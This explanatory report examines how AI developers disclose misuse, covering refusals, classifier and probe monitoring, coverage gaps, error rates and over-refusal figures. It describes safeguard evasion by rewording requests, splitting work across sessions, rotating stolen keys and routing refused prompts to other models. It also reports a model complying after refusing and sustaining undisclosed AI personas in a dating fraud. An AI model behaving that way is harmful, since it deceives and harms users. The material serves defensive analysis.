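# AI developers' threat reports: what providers should disclose about refusals, monitoring and threat-intelligence partnerships

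## What AI threat reports are and who uses them

A threat report is an AI developer's public account of misuse of its models that it found and acted on. The developer usually describes who the misusers appeared to be, what they asked the model to do and how it responded, which nearly always includes closing their accounts. Security companies wrote about hackers in much the same way long before chatbots existed. AI developers can also include the attacker's own prompts, which outside investigators rarely have and which sometimes come from the planning stage of an operation.

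Most reports mention the same few safety measures: the model refused, monitoring caught the activity, and the company told its partners. They give far less detail on how well these measures worked.

### From prompt to published case

A hypothetical fraudster wants the passwords of staff at a freight company. He opens an account through a VPN, which hides where he is connecting from, and asks the model for an email in the name of the company's IT desk, warning staff that their passwords expire at midnight. The model declines, which is called a refusal. A block by a separate filter is not a refusal, because the model itself has not declined. He tries again, posing as a trainer preparing a course on phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into handing over passwords), and the model writes the email. Then he asks for a copy of the company's login page.

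Meanwhile a classifier, an automated detector, scores the requests and answers for signs of prohibited use. If an exchange scores above a threshold set by the developer, the classifier blocks it, flags it or sends it to a person. The email scores below the threshold, but the login page scores above it, so the account joins a queue for human review.

None of this happens if the classifier never examines the traffic. Coverage is the share of a provider's traffic, products and customers that a detector examines, and it may be well below 100%. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and answers, so an investigator may find nothing to read a week later. Detectors also make mistakes in the traffic they do examine. Recall is the share of real misuse that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that it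 wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is low, because legitimate activity is far more common than misuse.

In this case the flag is correct. An investigator reads the conversations, finds two more accounts paid for with the same card, and notes the web domain where the fraudster planned to put his fake page. The domain is an indicator of compromise, a concrete trace of an attack that others can search for. Network addresses and file hashes (short fingerprints of files) are other examples. The freight company could search its email logs for the domain today. Stealing passwords through a copied login page is an attack technique, a method the attacker can keep using after changing servers or files. Security teams often label techniques using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives known techniques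 standard names and numbers.

The investigator bans the three accounts. She shares the domain with an email provider and a rival AI developer through a threat-intelligence partnership, an arrangement for passing indicators and findings privately between companies or to governments. Four months later, her employer publishes a case study. It states that a financially motivated actor tried to use the model for phishing, that the model declined, and that the company banned the accounts and shared its findings with partners. All of this is accurate, but the case study omits the second attempt, which worked; the email that scored below the threshold; and the number of days between the first prompt and the ban.

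Real investigations can start elsewhere. In the cases in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), the company's analysts first saw activity from servers and accounts they already associated with known hacking groups, then alerted OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The inquiry behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham research institute with a website full of copied academic work.

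A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is closer to the invented one. In May 2026 a classifier on Claude, Anthropic's model, blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The classifier had stopped every exchange tied to the request, but staff looked further because the work was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform used a zero data retention service to hide the content of its traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with the affected AI developers and government authorities. Anthropic also disclosed that the operator was back within days,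 the kind of detail missing from the freight company's case study.

### Who publishes, and how often

The practice began with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), published on 14 February. OpenAI announced that it had terminated accounts belonging to five groups, two affiliated with China and one each with Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly used its models for translation, research on public sources, finding coding errors and simple programming. OpenAI judged that its models gave such groups only limited help, and conceded that it could not stop every instance of misuse. Microsoft published a companion piece the same day that supplied most of the technical detail, including a list of nine ways attackers use language models. It was working with MITRE to add these to public catalogues of attack techniques. Microsoft also promised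 to notify other AI providers when it detected a known attacker on their services.

For the next two years OpenAI published a larger report roughly every four months. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024) came out in May 2024, and *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2024) followed in October. The company then settled on the title *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which it used for its February 2025 report (OpenAI, 2025). The June 2025 edition covered ten cases, from deceptive job schemes to comment spam. In the October 2025 edition, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted more than 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported.

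In 2026 OpenAI moved towards shorter, more frequent reports, each on one or two operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) came out in June. In August the company described the Russian institute and a Cambodian scam operation that TechRadar covered in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* on 30 September and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on 8 October. The reports on influence operations tend to follow a template of actor, behaviour and impact. OpenAI rates impact on the Breakout Scale, which grades a campaign by how far it spreads across platforms and into real audiences.

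Anthropic publishes less often and at greater length. It issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a largely autonomous espionage campaign, and outside researchers criticized the report for giving defenders few traces to search for. The September 2026 report covers nine months of cases in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, biological misuse and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Google's threat analysts also publish a series. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the 16 November edition, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini models, so it is broader than a developer's account of its own platform. In March 2026, Microsoft published further research on how attackers use AI.

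The companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI promised in 2024 to inform the public "when warranted", and Microsoft "as appropriate". Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, not typical misuse. The reports therefore don't show how common misuse is. OpenAI's count of 40 networks doesn't either, because it includes only those the company found and decided to report.

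### Neighbouring documents

Developers publish or file several other documents that readers can mistake for threat reports. The freight fraudster would look different in each.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the results of its capability and safety tests. It might show how often the model wrote phishing emails for testers before release, but it could not mention the fraudster, who appeared later. Enforcement statistics are counts over a period, such as the number of accounts a company banned in a quarter. The fraudster would add three to that total, but the count would not show whether the company was right about him. Legally required incident reports go to a public authority, under a statute that sets a deadline and defines which events are serious enough to report. One phishing attempt against one freight company would probably not qualify.

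Only the threat report describes what an individual attacker did. This makes it the most useful of these documents for learning how attackers work, but a poor basis for judging how often a safeguard fails.

### Four readers

OpenAI addressed its June 2026 findings to industry, governments, civil society and the public. Readers in these groups have quite different questions.

A security engineer reading a threat report wants to know whether attackers hit her company and whether anyone monitors the company's own use of the model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a case that raises both questions. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also stole AI keys, the credentials a company's software uses to call a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other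 organisations. Anthropic describes several victims only by type, such as an airline or an energy company. This protects the victims, but an engineer at one of the unnamed supplier's customers cannot tell from the description that the breach affects her company. Editors face a similar problem. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that an Iranian operation had placed in about a dozen publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, noted that the company did not identify any of the publications.

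Other AI developers use threat reports to check whether the same people are now on their own services, as they often are. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. The developer of the chikungunya platform built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic also reported that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's best-protected public model. They switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. To find such users on its own service, a developer needs account details and prompt patterns while the accounts are still live, so a report published months later comes too late.

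Regulators care less about individual cases than about the rate at which each company misses misuse, and whether that rate is improving. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba, but that figure counts only what Anthropic observed, and the account of the campaign includes no estimate of what went unobserved. Regulators also have to consider the publisher's interests. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered Chinese campaigns against American data centres and against OpenAI's own reputation. OpenAI found no sign that the data-centre campaign had spread beyond its own accounts, and rated the reputation campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale. The findings may well be sound, but a regulator could fairly ask why OpenAI chose these cases over others.

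Another audience is ordinary users whom a developer bans by mistake. Many of the signals in published cases also fit innocent people: a VPN, an email address from a privacy service, a machine-generated username. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in a case about buying parts for Russian weapons makers, where each request looked mundane by itself. It also declined to assert that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. Its systems can require some users to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. Users banned by mistake want to know what triggered the flag, whether a person reviewed it and how to get their accounts back.

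### Typical sentences and what they leave open

The sentences below come from three publishers, and each deals with one of the familiar safety measures.

| Published sentence | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, on a Chinese group's requests for malicious code: "the model adhered to established ethical guidelines, declining to provide such assistance" | How many such requests did the group make, and how many got an answer? Did rewording help? Did the model itself decline each time, or did a filter step in? |
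| Anthropic, on a user gathering intelligence about microwave weapons: "We detected and banned the account associated with the actor" | What raised the alarm, and how long had the account been running by then? Does the same detector examine business customers' traffic? How many legitimate researchers did it flag? |
| Nimmo and colleagues, on OpenAI's general practice: "we ban accounts and, where appropriate, share insights with partners" | Which partners? Did they receive indicators or a summary, and how soon? Did anyone warn the targets? |

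Other passages give more detail. OpenAI disclosed that when one group asked ChatGPT to design a system for monitoring online opinion, the model produced about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with no ideas for collecting it. A reader can judge from this roughly what the group gained. Anthropic listed a network address, web domains and the names of mobile apps behind a network of fraudulent dating services, all of which a security engineer can search for.

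Those details mostly concern the attackers. The companies have said less about their own detectors, even when asked. The security news site Dark Reading asked OpenAI precisely what it does to disrupt malicious actors, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

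## Refusals: what "the model refused" tells a reader

Refusal is usually the first safety measure a misuser meets. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts likely linked to Russian-speaking criminals, ends with a typical claim: "Our models refused direct exploit and keylogger requests." (A keylogger secretly records what someone types.) The same accounts still obtained working code for many parts of a malware kit, including ones that extract saved passwords from browsers. OpenAI explains that such code is not malicious in itself and that the criminals could have found equivalent help in public sources. The claim about refusals is consistent with this because it covers only the obviously malicious requests. It leaves out how many there were, which model received them and how much of the group's work they made up.

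### Declined, blocked or partly answered

Readers can take "refused" to mean that the model declined, that a classifier blocked the exchange, or that the model gave a partial or harmless answer. An engineer needs to know which of these happened, because they fail in different ways. Developers train refusal into a model, so it can change with every new version, but they can retune a classifier without changing the model. Nobody can judge whether a partial answer was a success or a failure without reading it.

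Developers know that a model's refusal differs from a block by another safeguard. OpenAI listed trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as separate layers of protection on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in 2026. Threat reports are less precise about these layers. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic credits a classifier with blocking every exchange tied to the grant application, then describes the platform behind it as diverting requests that Claude "would refuse to answer", so a reader cannot tell whether Claude itself refused any requests.

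OpenAI's June 2026 report on Chinese influence operations describes a refusal and a partial answer. One group of accounts asked for public information about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and then for short insults to post at his team's account on X. OpenAI states that its models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. A second group asked for the design of a system to monitor online opinion, and received the 500 words of general advice on data storage described earlier. That request would count as answered in a tally of refusals, but might well be left out of a tally of harmful answers. The second group also generated large batches of comments, some meant to harass Chinese dissidents. OpenAI does not explain why its models refused to attack Li but apparently helped with attacks on other dissidents.

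Some products can now also pass a query to a different model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on certain sensitive topics. The user gets a reply, which may be good, but it doesn't come from the model they chose. Calling this a refusal is a matter of convention, and outside testers have already done so.

### What happened after the refusal

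A refusal denies someone the model's help with one request, but they may still go ahead without it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains the best-documented example. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who is now prime minister. The proposed plan had six parts, including negative comments about her, complaints from fake foreign residents and anger over American tariffs. The model refused to advise on it. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish the text. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and found one of the campaign's hashtags circulating in small quantities on several sites.

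The user mainly used ChatGPT to polish status reports, and OpenAI mentions no refusal of that work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) limits the refusal to planning the campaign against Takaichi and mentions the editing requests. Someone who saw only the headline, however, would think the model had refused all of the user's requests.

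Anthropic's September 2026 report gives more detail about refusals that did not stop the user. A user linked to China's security services asked Claude for a weekly report used in suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". In a related case, Anthropic admits, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard interrupted it. Claude also refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian security units, but the safeguards let through many of the same units' requests for surveillance software. One result was a browser extension that harvested people's identities from social networks. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia met full or partial refusals at several points, and Claude identified one of its documents as material for political defamation,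 but the company kept building towards the same capability.

In most of these cases, Claude refused requests that stated a harmful purpose but helped with requests for tools or text that didn't state one. This limits what readers can infer from refusals. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from fairly unsophisticated people, since skilled actors hide their intent. If so, a high refusal rate on such requests mostly shows how well the safeguards work against amateurs.

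Other reports do not mention refusals at all. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the Cambodian network mentioned earlier used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims and create images of forged passports and legal notices, but does not mention whether the model declined any of this. OpenAI's August account of the sham Russian institute does not mention refusals either. A reader cannot tell whether the model refused nothing or OpenAI left the refusals out.

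### Five biological cases

Anthropic's five biological cases had quite different outcomes, although all of them involved research that could serve either medicine or weapons.

In the chikungunya case the classifier worked as intended. Once back on Claude, however, the operator changed the platform to send biology prompts to other, more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this. It also helped edit papers and other outputs from the chikungunya research, which had continued in the meantime. Once a platform sends its riskiest requests to a competitor, Anthropic sees fewer of them, and its count of refusals and blocks falls. The drop would look like a decline in misuse to anyone tracking refusals over time.

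In the second case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how highly pathogenic bird flu strains adapt to mammals. All the exchanges ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifiers on its stronger models push such users to models that can help them less. That is plausible, but Anthropic does not report whether the researcher tried a stronger model first, or how many requests a classifier blocked. Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical, but it included study design, which most scientists would not consider clerical work. A refusal rate for Anthropic's best models would not cover these exchanges.

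A far stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. It wrote the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistical plan. The classifiers did not block the work, which Anthropic attributes to the project's dual-use nature and its focus on weakening the virus. The applicant was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers sharing a reseller's account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A refusal rate for that account would have combined this applicant's requests with those of the other customers.

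The last two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other drugs. Another redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and asked Claude to keep the identity of some of them vague in progress reports. Both projects went ahead largely unimpeded, and Anthropic writes that "this was by design". Its classifier is meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm, while these projects dealt with new compounds that could become medicines. Anthropic banned the two accounts because the users were in countries it does not serve.

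"Not blocked" can therefore mean either that a safeguard missed a request it should have caught or that the developer had decided to allow such requests. Outsiders can count the misses only if they know what the safeguard is supposed to stop. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably infer a user's intent in highly technical work of this kind, and that developers should offer their most advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted.

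### Deception that no single exchange reveals

In another of Anthropic's cases, the model had almost nothing to refuse. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 Claude-based personas, which sent roughly 2.4 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio also hired people for video calls and other tasks to reassure suspicious users. Users paid for continued contact by buying in-app coins.

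Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and according to Anthropic, no exchange on its own revealed the deception or how the studio made money. But the instructions also told the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls, which might have suggested deception. In a few sampled cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but stayed in character.

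Even so, most of the messages were small talk and flirtation, and a model that refused to write them would be useless for legitimate companion apps. The fraud lay in what users believed about the app, in its payment system and in the number of conversations. Tests that score one exchange at a time would find almost no failures in these messages, though Anthropic found that at least 25,000 people received them.

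### What a refusal rate is a rate of

The September 2026 report comes closest to giving a live refusal rate in its account of an Iranian actor who built tools for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were malicious on their face, but that rate covers only the requests that were easiest to recognise. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently on the rest of the work, and the actor used Claude to help build a Windows program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

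A company could truthfully publish very different figures for the same attack, depending on what it counts. Suppose an attacker sends 400 requests in 40 sessions, and 20 of the requests are openly malicious. The model refuses 18 of those 20 and answers everything else. It has refused 90% of the openly malicious requests, but only 4.5% of all requests. If the 18 refusals fall in six sessions, the model refused something in 15% of sessions. If the attacker still ends up with working malware, the safeguards stopped zero out of one campaign.

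Providers should also state which model version a refusal rate applies to and the date of the safeguards in place. Anthropic's cases cover nine months and several generations of Claude, and the bird flu researcher switched models partway through when Anthropic retired the first. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous paper that tested the model's classifier on harmless academic questions, warns that the results may differ once Anthropic retunes it.

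### Twenty attempts at 95%

Even a well-defined rate per attempt can mislead when people keep trying. Suppose a model refuses 95% of attempts at some harmful request, and each attempt is independent of the rest, like separate rolls of a die. The chance that it refuses 20 attempts in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that it answers at least once is the remainder:

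1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

If a model refuses at rate *r*, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts is 1 − *r*ⁿ. Raising the refusal rate to 99% cuts that chance to 18% for 20 attempts, but an attacker who makes 69 attempts still has a 50% chance.

Some attackers can make many more attempts than that. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning, which the company wanted as training material. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the company used those to launch a larger campaign. Anthropic does not give the exact share, but even a rejection rate of 99.9% would have let through about 12.

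Real attempts are not independent, though, so 64% can be too high or too low. It is too high for someone who keeps repeating a request that the model always refuses. If a model always refuses half of all harmful requests and refuses the other half 90% of the time, its average refusal rate is still 95%. Twenty attempts at a request from the second half succeed at least once 88% of the time, so an attacker who tries a single harmful request 20 times has, on average, a 44% chance of success. The 64% figure can be too low for attackers who learn from refusals, because their later attempts may succeed far more than 5% of the time.

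The developer can also respond, perhaps by banning the account after the third attempt. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more conservatively, and on more dual-use topics, for users flagged as potentially high risk. The calculation is still worth doing because a 95% refusal rate sounds like near-complete protection, which it may not be against a persistent attacker.

### Test results and over-refusal

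Developers publish most of their refusal figures in system cards and launch announcements, where the requests come from testers. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get past a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share the model let through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model itself, with classifiers as a further layer. If the classifiers caught four in five of the requests that the model let through, the two layers together would stop 98.3% of all requests. This is another reason to report refusals and blocks separately as well as together.

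A model that refused everything would score 100% on such a test, so a refusal rate means little without the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Improving one rate can worsen the other. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that on cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless work. These classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

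The refusal figures for Fable 5 vary widely because they count different things. Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. At launch, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of them.

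All four can be true. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology or hacking, so a safeguard could trigger on almost every biology question and still appear in few sessions. The 5% also includes justified triggers, so it is not an over-refusal rate. On Agents' Last Exam, "refused" included tasks that Fable 5 had handed over to the weaker Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so a careless tester could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. To address this, Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Threat reports could use the same approach.

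None of these test rates can be applied directly to live use. Testers decide how many of their prompts are malicious and how obvious the malice is, whereas real misuse is mixed in with a great deal of ordinary work. A determined person also reacts to a refusal, unlike a fixed set of prompts. OpenAI sensibly checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, but passing that check is weak evidence that Astra would resist jailbreaks nobody has found yet. Astra can also treat flagged users more strictly, so a single model may have several refusal rates.

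Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note cautioning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The note was about tests of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, but refusal tests have the same limitation.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

A refusal disclosure should show what the person asked for, what they got and how the safeguards performed. It does not need to include the wording that got past the model. The disclosure for the invented freight-company fraudster could fit in a short table.

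| Field | Entry for the freight fraudster |
|---|---|
| Model, safeguard version and dates | The model and classifier versions in use on 3 March, when he made all his requests |
| What the company counted | Three requests for phishing material, in one session on one account |
| Outcome of each request | One declined by the model; none blocked by a classifier; none partly answered or passed to a weaker model; two answered in full |
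| What the safeguards should stop | Phishing emails and copied login pages, so both answers were failures |
| What he obtained | A usable email and a copy of the company's login page |
| What followed the first refusal | He got the email on his second attempt, the same day |
| Other routes | Two more accounts paid for with the same card; no sign that he used another developer's model |
| Test results for the same versions | The share of phishing requests refused, and the share of harmless requests for anti-phishing training material refused by mistake |

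## Monitoring: coverage, thresholds and error rates

Monitoring has to catch the misuse that a model doesn't refuse, such as the freight fraudster's copied login page. Threat reports tend to describe monitoring with a single verb, such as "detected" or "identified". The engineers who build the detectors have published much more detail in technical papers, including some error rates, though most of those rates come from tests rather than live misuse.

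### From log entry to ban

A provider's account records usually include an email address, a payment method, network addresses and the time of each request. They may also include the prompts and answers. Anthropic used both kinds of record when it investigated a user who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. Account data and flagged content linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

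Two kinds of automated detector score this material. A text classifier is a second language model that reads the conversation, which can be accurate but is expensive to run on every exchange. A probe is a much smaller statistical model that reads the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). Because the main model has already done most of the computing, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

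Providers can combine a probe with a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for Anthropic in which a probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. If the average passes a threshold, a text classifier based on a small Claude model also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe, and blocks the exchange if the result is high enough. The classifier reads each answer together with its prompt. Attackers had beaten an earlier version, which judged answers alone, by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words.

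Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The probe's threshold can be low because most of its alarms use only a little computing time. Google DeepMind's version puts two thresholds on the probe. The system lets through anything below the lower one, treats anything above the upper one as misuse, and sends the cases in between to a language model. In one configuration, the language model decided about 8% of cases.

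Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds to minimize a weighted total of missed attacks and false alarms on a validation set, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Both methods depend heavily on how many false alarms the company will tolerate, and a provider could publish that choice in a sentence. A threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 would mean little to an outsider, because another detector might give the same exchange a score of 0.4.

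A high score can block an exchange within seconds, but a ban may need evidence from many exchanges and a person to read them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and staff investigations. The paper does not report how many accounts a person reviewed before the ban, or how many flags the reviewers dismissed.

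Attackers can evade monitoring that scores each exchange separately by spreading their activity across sessions and accounts. A group in Yemen that was writing guidance software for rockets divided its requests among many sessions so that none showed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. In Bangladesh, one man producing fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. To catch either, a detector has to combine weak signals from multiple sessions and linked accounts, and it can use only the signals still in the provider's records.

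### Why most flags can be wrong

In formulas, the four measures of a detector's performance are as follows. These count accounts, though a provider could equally count exchanges or sessions:

- Coverage = accounts the detector examines ÷ all accounts
- Recall = malicious accounts flagged ÷ all malicious accounts
- False positive rate = legitimate accounts flagged ÷ all legitimate accounts
- Precision = malicious accounts flagged ÷ all accounts flagged

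Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its detector examines every account. The company is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Malicious accounts flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Malicious accounts missed | 100 | 400 |
| Legitimate accounts flagged | about 10,000 | about 500 |
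| Precision | about 8% | about 55% |

At the lower threshold the detector catches nine attackers in ten and wrongly flags only one legitimate user in a thousand, yet about eleven in twelve of its flags are wrong, because legitimate accounts outnumber malicious ones by 9,999 to 1. If *p* is the malicious share of accounts, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

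Precision therefore depends on how common misuse is as well as on the detector. With 10,000 malicious accounts instead of 1,000, the same detector at the lower threshold would have a precision of 47%. A company that publishes only its precision could report better figures each year because attacks were increasing, even if its detector had not improved.

Moving from the stricter threshold to the lower one catches 300 more attackers and wrongly flags about 9,500 more people, or about 32 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worth it depends on the misuse and on what happens to the people flagged. The burden might be small if each of them only has to confirm an email address, but automatically banning them all to stop a few hundred spammers would be hard to defend.

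Human review can make a provider's bans much more accurate than its flags. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the malicious accounts flagged at the lower threshold and clear 99% of the legitimate ones. The company then bans 855 malicious accounts and about 100 legitimate ones, so about 90% of its bans are correct, compared with only 8% of its flags. At 15 minutes per account, the reviews take about 2,700 hours, compared with 275 at the stricter threshold. A provider that reports precision needs to specify whether the figure refers to flags or bans.

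As with refusals, the provider needs to specify what its error rate counts. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and each exchange carries the same independent risk, someone who has 1,000 harmless exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A very low rate per exchange could still affect a large share of a service's heaviest users.

### Where the detectors look

All of this assumed that the detector examined every account. Suppose instead that it covers 80% of accounts, and that 500 of the 1,000 attackers use the other 20% because they have noticed that checks are weaker there. With 90% recall on the accounts it examines, the detector flags 450 attackers, so its recall across the whole service is 45%. Coverage figures are most useful when a provider breaks them down by product and contract.

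A provider has most control over its own chat product, where it runs the software and deals with the user directly. Anthropic (2026) says on its *Transparency Hub* that it detects child sexual abuse material on its "first-party services" by comparing uploads with the digital fingerprints of known material and using classifiers to find new material. It does not explain there what happens when someone uploads the same material to another company's product that runs on Claude.

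Such products reach the model through the developer interface, where different safeguards may apply. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots in which about a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit that ran the test, says it got comparable results on the web interface, so inactive safeguards may not explain the errors. Although these safeguards concerned the accuracy of election answers rather than attackers, a business building on Claude would want to know which safeguards it gets, and Anthropic's statement leaves that unclear.

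Figures on where misuse occurs are hard to interpret unless the provider also discloses its monitoring coverage. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Attackers may prefer it, or Anthropic may be better at detecting misuse there. The selection of accounts could also have raised the figure, because the study kept only cases with enough detail to match to known attack techniques, and coding sessions probably leave more detail than chats.

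Cloud companies also resell access to models. The developer may then know little about the user, and the contracts determine who keeps and reads the logs. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers unauthorised resellers at length but does not set out who monitors customers of authorised cloud services. Guru and colleagues drew on activity in the Claude app, Claude Code and the developer interface, and do not list cloud resale among their sources.

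Under zero data retention, a classifier or probe can in principle still score an exchange as it happens and block it. But the provider can't review past exchanges to follow up a tip or connect a harmless-looking request with earlier ones. Users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention even after Anthropic had banned the accounts it found. Anthropic now argues that developers must retain some data to offer advanced biological capabilities safely. It has not published the share of its traffic that runs without retention, which would show how large this gap in monitoring is.

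Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the misuse takes place inside a legitimate customer's account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. He rotated the keys so that his requests mixed with their owners' requests, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In the worked example, the accounts he used would count as legitimate. A detector that classifies accounts as malicious or legitimate will struggle with this kind of misuse, because catching it requires detecting a change in part of an account's traffic.

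Coverage varies by subject too. Anthropic launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development only shortly before its September report, after a year of investigating people who used Claude for such work. Some misuse also continues where the provider cannot monitor it. A consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

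### Estimating what the detectors missed

Recall is the hardest of the four measures to calculate because it requires the number of malicious accounts nobody found. A company may know that it caught 900 without knowing whether it missed 100 or 3,000. This also makes trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned actors they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their year to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. There are at least three ways to estimate recall, and each has a blind spot.

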